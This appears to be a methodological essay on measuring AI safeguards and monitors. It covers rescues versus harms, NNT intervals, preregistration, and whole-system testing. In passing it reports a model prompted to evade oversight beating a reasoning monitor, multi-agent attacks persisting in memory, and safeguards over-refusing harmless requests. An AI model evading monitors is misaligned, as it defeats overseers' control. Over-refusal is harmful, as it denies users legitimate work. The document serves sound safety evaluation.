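AI evaluations also need absolute counts because a safeguard can change how much an agent does. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns a company's written policies into checks on an agent's actions. On airline tasks, the share of the agent's record changes that broke the policy fell 26-fold, but the agent also made only a third as many changes. Some of the missing changes were presumably violations, and others may have been ones that customers needed. The violation rate doesn't distinguish between them, so it matters that *NOMOS* also reports task success. The size of the improvement also depends on the unit of counting.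 It was 26-fold if each action needed the customer's confirmation, and 14-fold if one confirmation could cover a batch.

### A model table

The next table applies these rules to a monitor for a coding agent, using invented numbers. For each run with a response, the evaluators restored an isolated copy from the moment of the alarm and let it continue without the response. A bad ending means the task failed or the agent did damage.

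| Compared with recording alarms and doing nothing | Routine coding | Security work | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Runs** | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| **Runs with an alarm** | 270 | 80 | 350 |
| **Runs with a response** | 240 | 75 | 315 |
| **Rescues** | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| **Harms** | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| **Bad either way, with an alarm** | 100 | 15 | 115 |
| **Bad either way, no alarm** | 290 | 30 | 320 |
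| **Good either way** | 8,535 | 930 | 9,465 |
| **Serious bad endings prevented** | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| **Serious bad endings caused** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Endings that differed by chance** | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| **Staff hours spent on alarms** | 27 | 8 | 35 |
| **Median delay per response** | 2 min | 9 min | 3 min |

Of the 10,000 runs, 470 ended badly, compared with the 500 that would have done so without any responses. A company that published only success rates would report a rise from 95.0% to 95.3%, which would hide the 35 good runs that the responses spoiled. The system rescued 65 runs (one in 154) and harmed 35 (one in 286). About one response in 5 rescued a run, and about one in 9 harmed one.

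The columns for the two groups show that only routine coding benefited. Both groups would have had a 5% failure rate without the responses. With them, bad endings fell from 450 to 405 in routine coding but rose from 50 to 65 in security work. Turning the responses off for security work would raise the overall net gain from 30 runs to 45.

Severity could have reversed that conclusion. If the responses had prevented several disasters in security work, they might have been worth keeping despite 20 spoiled runs. Here they prevented one serious bad ending and caused two, which gives no reason to keep them, although three cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. For rare catastrophes, a company can't observe the rescues, so it would have to publish its refusals next to the reduction in risk that it assumes.

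Splitting the runs that ended badly either way by whether they raised an alarm shows where improvement is possible. A better monitor could help with the 320 that raised no alarm. The other 115 would need an earlier alarm or a better response.

The evaluators filled in the row on chance by continuing each of the 315 runs a second time without a response. The two endings differed in 16 cases, so roughly 8 of the apparent rescues and 8 of the apparent harms could be due to chance. Real systems can vary far more. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the results of two runs of the same attack on the same unprotected model correlated at only 0.62.

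The heading states the comparison because readers can easily miss what a score leaves out. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore a public dashboard of AI safety ratings. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and the volunteers rated their own understanding, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

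### Confidence intervals for the NNT

If the table came from 10,000 real runs, the net gain of 0.30 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.50. Dividing 1 by each of these gives a net NNT of 333, with an interval from about 200 to 960. The interval is lopsided because a small change in a small effect changes the NNT a lot.

The calculation fails when the effect could be zero. When Xiao and colleagues gave an agent with outdated information a fresh look at its surroundings, the net gain was 6.6 points, with an approximate interval from −2.9 to 16.1. Dividing 100 by each of these figures gives an NNT of 15 and interval ends of −34 and 6. That interval makes no sense, because it excludes the estimate of 15 and includes zero, which is not a possible NNT.

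Altman explained the reason in *Confidence intervals for the number needed to treat* (1998). As a benefit shrinks towards zero, the NNT grows without limit. Once the benefit becomes a loss, the NNT becomes a number needed to harm, which starts at infinity and falls as the loss grows. The true interval therefore has two parts. The fresh look might produce one more success in as few as 6 runs, do nothing, or produce one more failure in as few as 34. Altman writes this as NNTB 15 (NNTH 34 to ∞ to NNTB 6), where B stands for benefit and H for harm.

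Few readers will find that notation easy, so a company should first give the difference in success rates with its interval, then add the NNT. Separate figures for rescues and harms are simpler, since neither can fall below zero. In the invented table, the intervals are 121 to 199 runs per rescue and 205 to 410 runs per harm.

A laboratory should also report the counts behind any ratio of rescues to harms. The table's 65 rescues and 35 harms have the same ratio as 13 rescues and 7 harms, but McNemar's test gives p = 0.004 for the larger counts and p = 0.26 for the smaller ones, a difference between rescues and harms that chance could easily produce.

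### Choosing the tests in advance

A company that runs twenty tests can publish only the three that went well. Registering the tests in advance prevents this, because readers can see which results are missing. In the SAKIKO study, for example, Li and Li fixed several things before they opened the final test data: the changes they would make to each model's internal activity, the strength of those changes, and the threshold for making them. They also fixed ten conditions for claiming that an intervention repairs a model's decisions, including enough cases, a better result than random changes of the same strength, and sufficiently good confidence bounds. If any condition failed, they would decline the claim and report which condition it was.

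Li and Li declined to make two claims that looked promising. One condition concerned how often a wrong decision became right, rather than wrong in a new way, when the intervention changed it. This happened 63% of the time for Gemma-2-9B and 58% for Qwen3-4B. The paper's figures imply 17 of 27 decisions and 37 of 64, which give intervals of roughly 44% to 78% and 46% to 69%. Both intervals include 50%, where a changed decision is as likely to be wrong as right. Li and Li also dropped one benchmark before testing any intervention on it, partly because the model's answers changed too often when they reworded the questions.

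Setting a limit on harm in advance can change the verdict on a safeguard. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested safeguards on AI assistants for biology and set a limit of 20% on the share of harmless requests they could block. Both systems tested against the limit failed, with upper confidence bounds of 51.8% and 40.9% on that share. Without the limit, the safeguards might have looked successful, because they did separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

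A registered condition can still be badly chosen. For example, a system could meet Li and Li's limit on broken decisions by rarely intervening. Publishing the conditions at least lets critics see this. The scorecard in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gives readers some of what they need to judge a test. It includes a number needed to harm and records whether the researchers registered the evaluation in advance, blinded the assessors, and checked how much the result depended on their choice of analysis.

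A company comparing two safeguards should also set the same limit on the share of harmless requests each may refuse, because otherwise a stricter setting can look like a better safeguard. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) sets such a limit when it tests whether reviewing a model's answers adds anything to filtering the requests.

### Better scores and safer systems

In September 2026, Wu, Zhang and Yu argued that better safeguard scores do not show that a system is safer. Several other studies support this. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* found that the AI provider's own block improved the separation of harmful from harmless requests by 55.3 points. Of two controllers added downstream, one reduced the separation by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged. An evaluator who tested only the complete system could have wrongly credited the controllers with the improvement.

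Testing each part alone has the opposite problem. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measured seven safeguards separately, then together. The separate results implied that the full set would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the separate results also overstated how well the full set stopped attacks.

Attackers can also go around a safeguard. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in systems of several cooperating agents, describes attacks that enter by one route, survive in an agent's memory and gain authority by another. Blocking one of these steps protects the system only if no other route remains open. Stopping an attack may not undo its effects, which may already have spread to other agents, files or passwords. A company that counted each blocked step as a rescue would overstate its rescues.

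The argument is sound as a warning, but scores for individual safeguards are still useful. They help engineers find the weak part, and a filter that misses most attacks in a test is unlikely to stop them in use. To claim that a system has become safer, however, a laboratory needs results for the whole system with and without the change, including how much harmless work it still completes.

### Practical objections

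Companies may worry that publishing results will help attackers, and some details would. *False Floors* found that an attacker who had to choose one attack template for five models gained no measurable advantage over a fixed attack, but one who knew which model it faced and chose a template for each did better. Information that lets someone tailor an attack therefore deserves more protection than totals. The number of harmless runs that a safeguard spoiled would help an attacker little, and companies already publish attack success rates, which are more revealing. A breakdown of missed attacks by language or type of user could show attackers where a safeguard is weakest, so a company could give that breakdown to an outside auditor and publish the harms by group.

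Withholding a safeguard to measure its effect could be unethical if a real person might get hurt. Evaluators can avoid most of this risk by replaying runs in isolated copies, comparing two active responses in live use, or removing the safeguard only for hired testers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how to use the last method for account bans. Testers who trigger a ban keep their accounts, but the developer tells them they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate test measures how long a ban delays an attacker. None of these methods shows exactly what would happen to the public without the safeguard, but where the stakes are high, that uncertainty is better than experimenting on people who haven't agreed to it.

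Evaluators can limit how much they label. In the invented table, a rescue or harm could occur only in the 315 runs with a response, so only those runs need a second ending. Evaluators can check a random sample of the 9,650 runs without an alarm. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 33 bad endings, which would put the true share of bad endings among those runs between about 2.4% and 4.6%.

Automated judges can do some of the labelling. Emmerson and colleagues found that language models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. But one of the two models refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. If judges refuse most often when an answer is dangerous, leaving out the missing scores makes a system look safer than it is. A company should therefore report how many labels are missing and have people check a sample of the labels the judges did produce.

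Finally, each new model can change the results. Forkast reports that when testers prompted GPT-6 Astra to evade oversight, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught far less than it had with the previous model. This is a reason to date every table, name the model and safeguard versions, and repeat the test when either changes. Companies already measure some effects between releases. Anthropic, for example, measured the drop in fallbacks when it narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards. To count the harms avoided, it would need to rerun a sample of the earlier fallback requests without the fallback and check how many users would have got a better answer.
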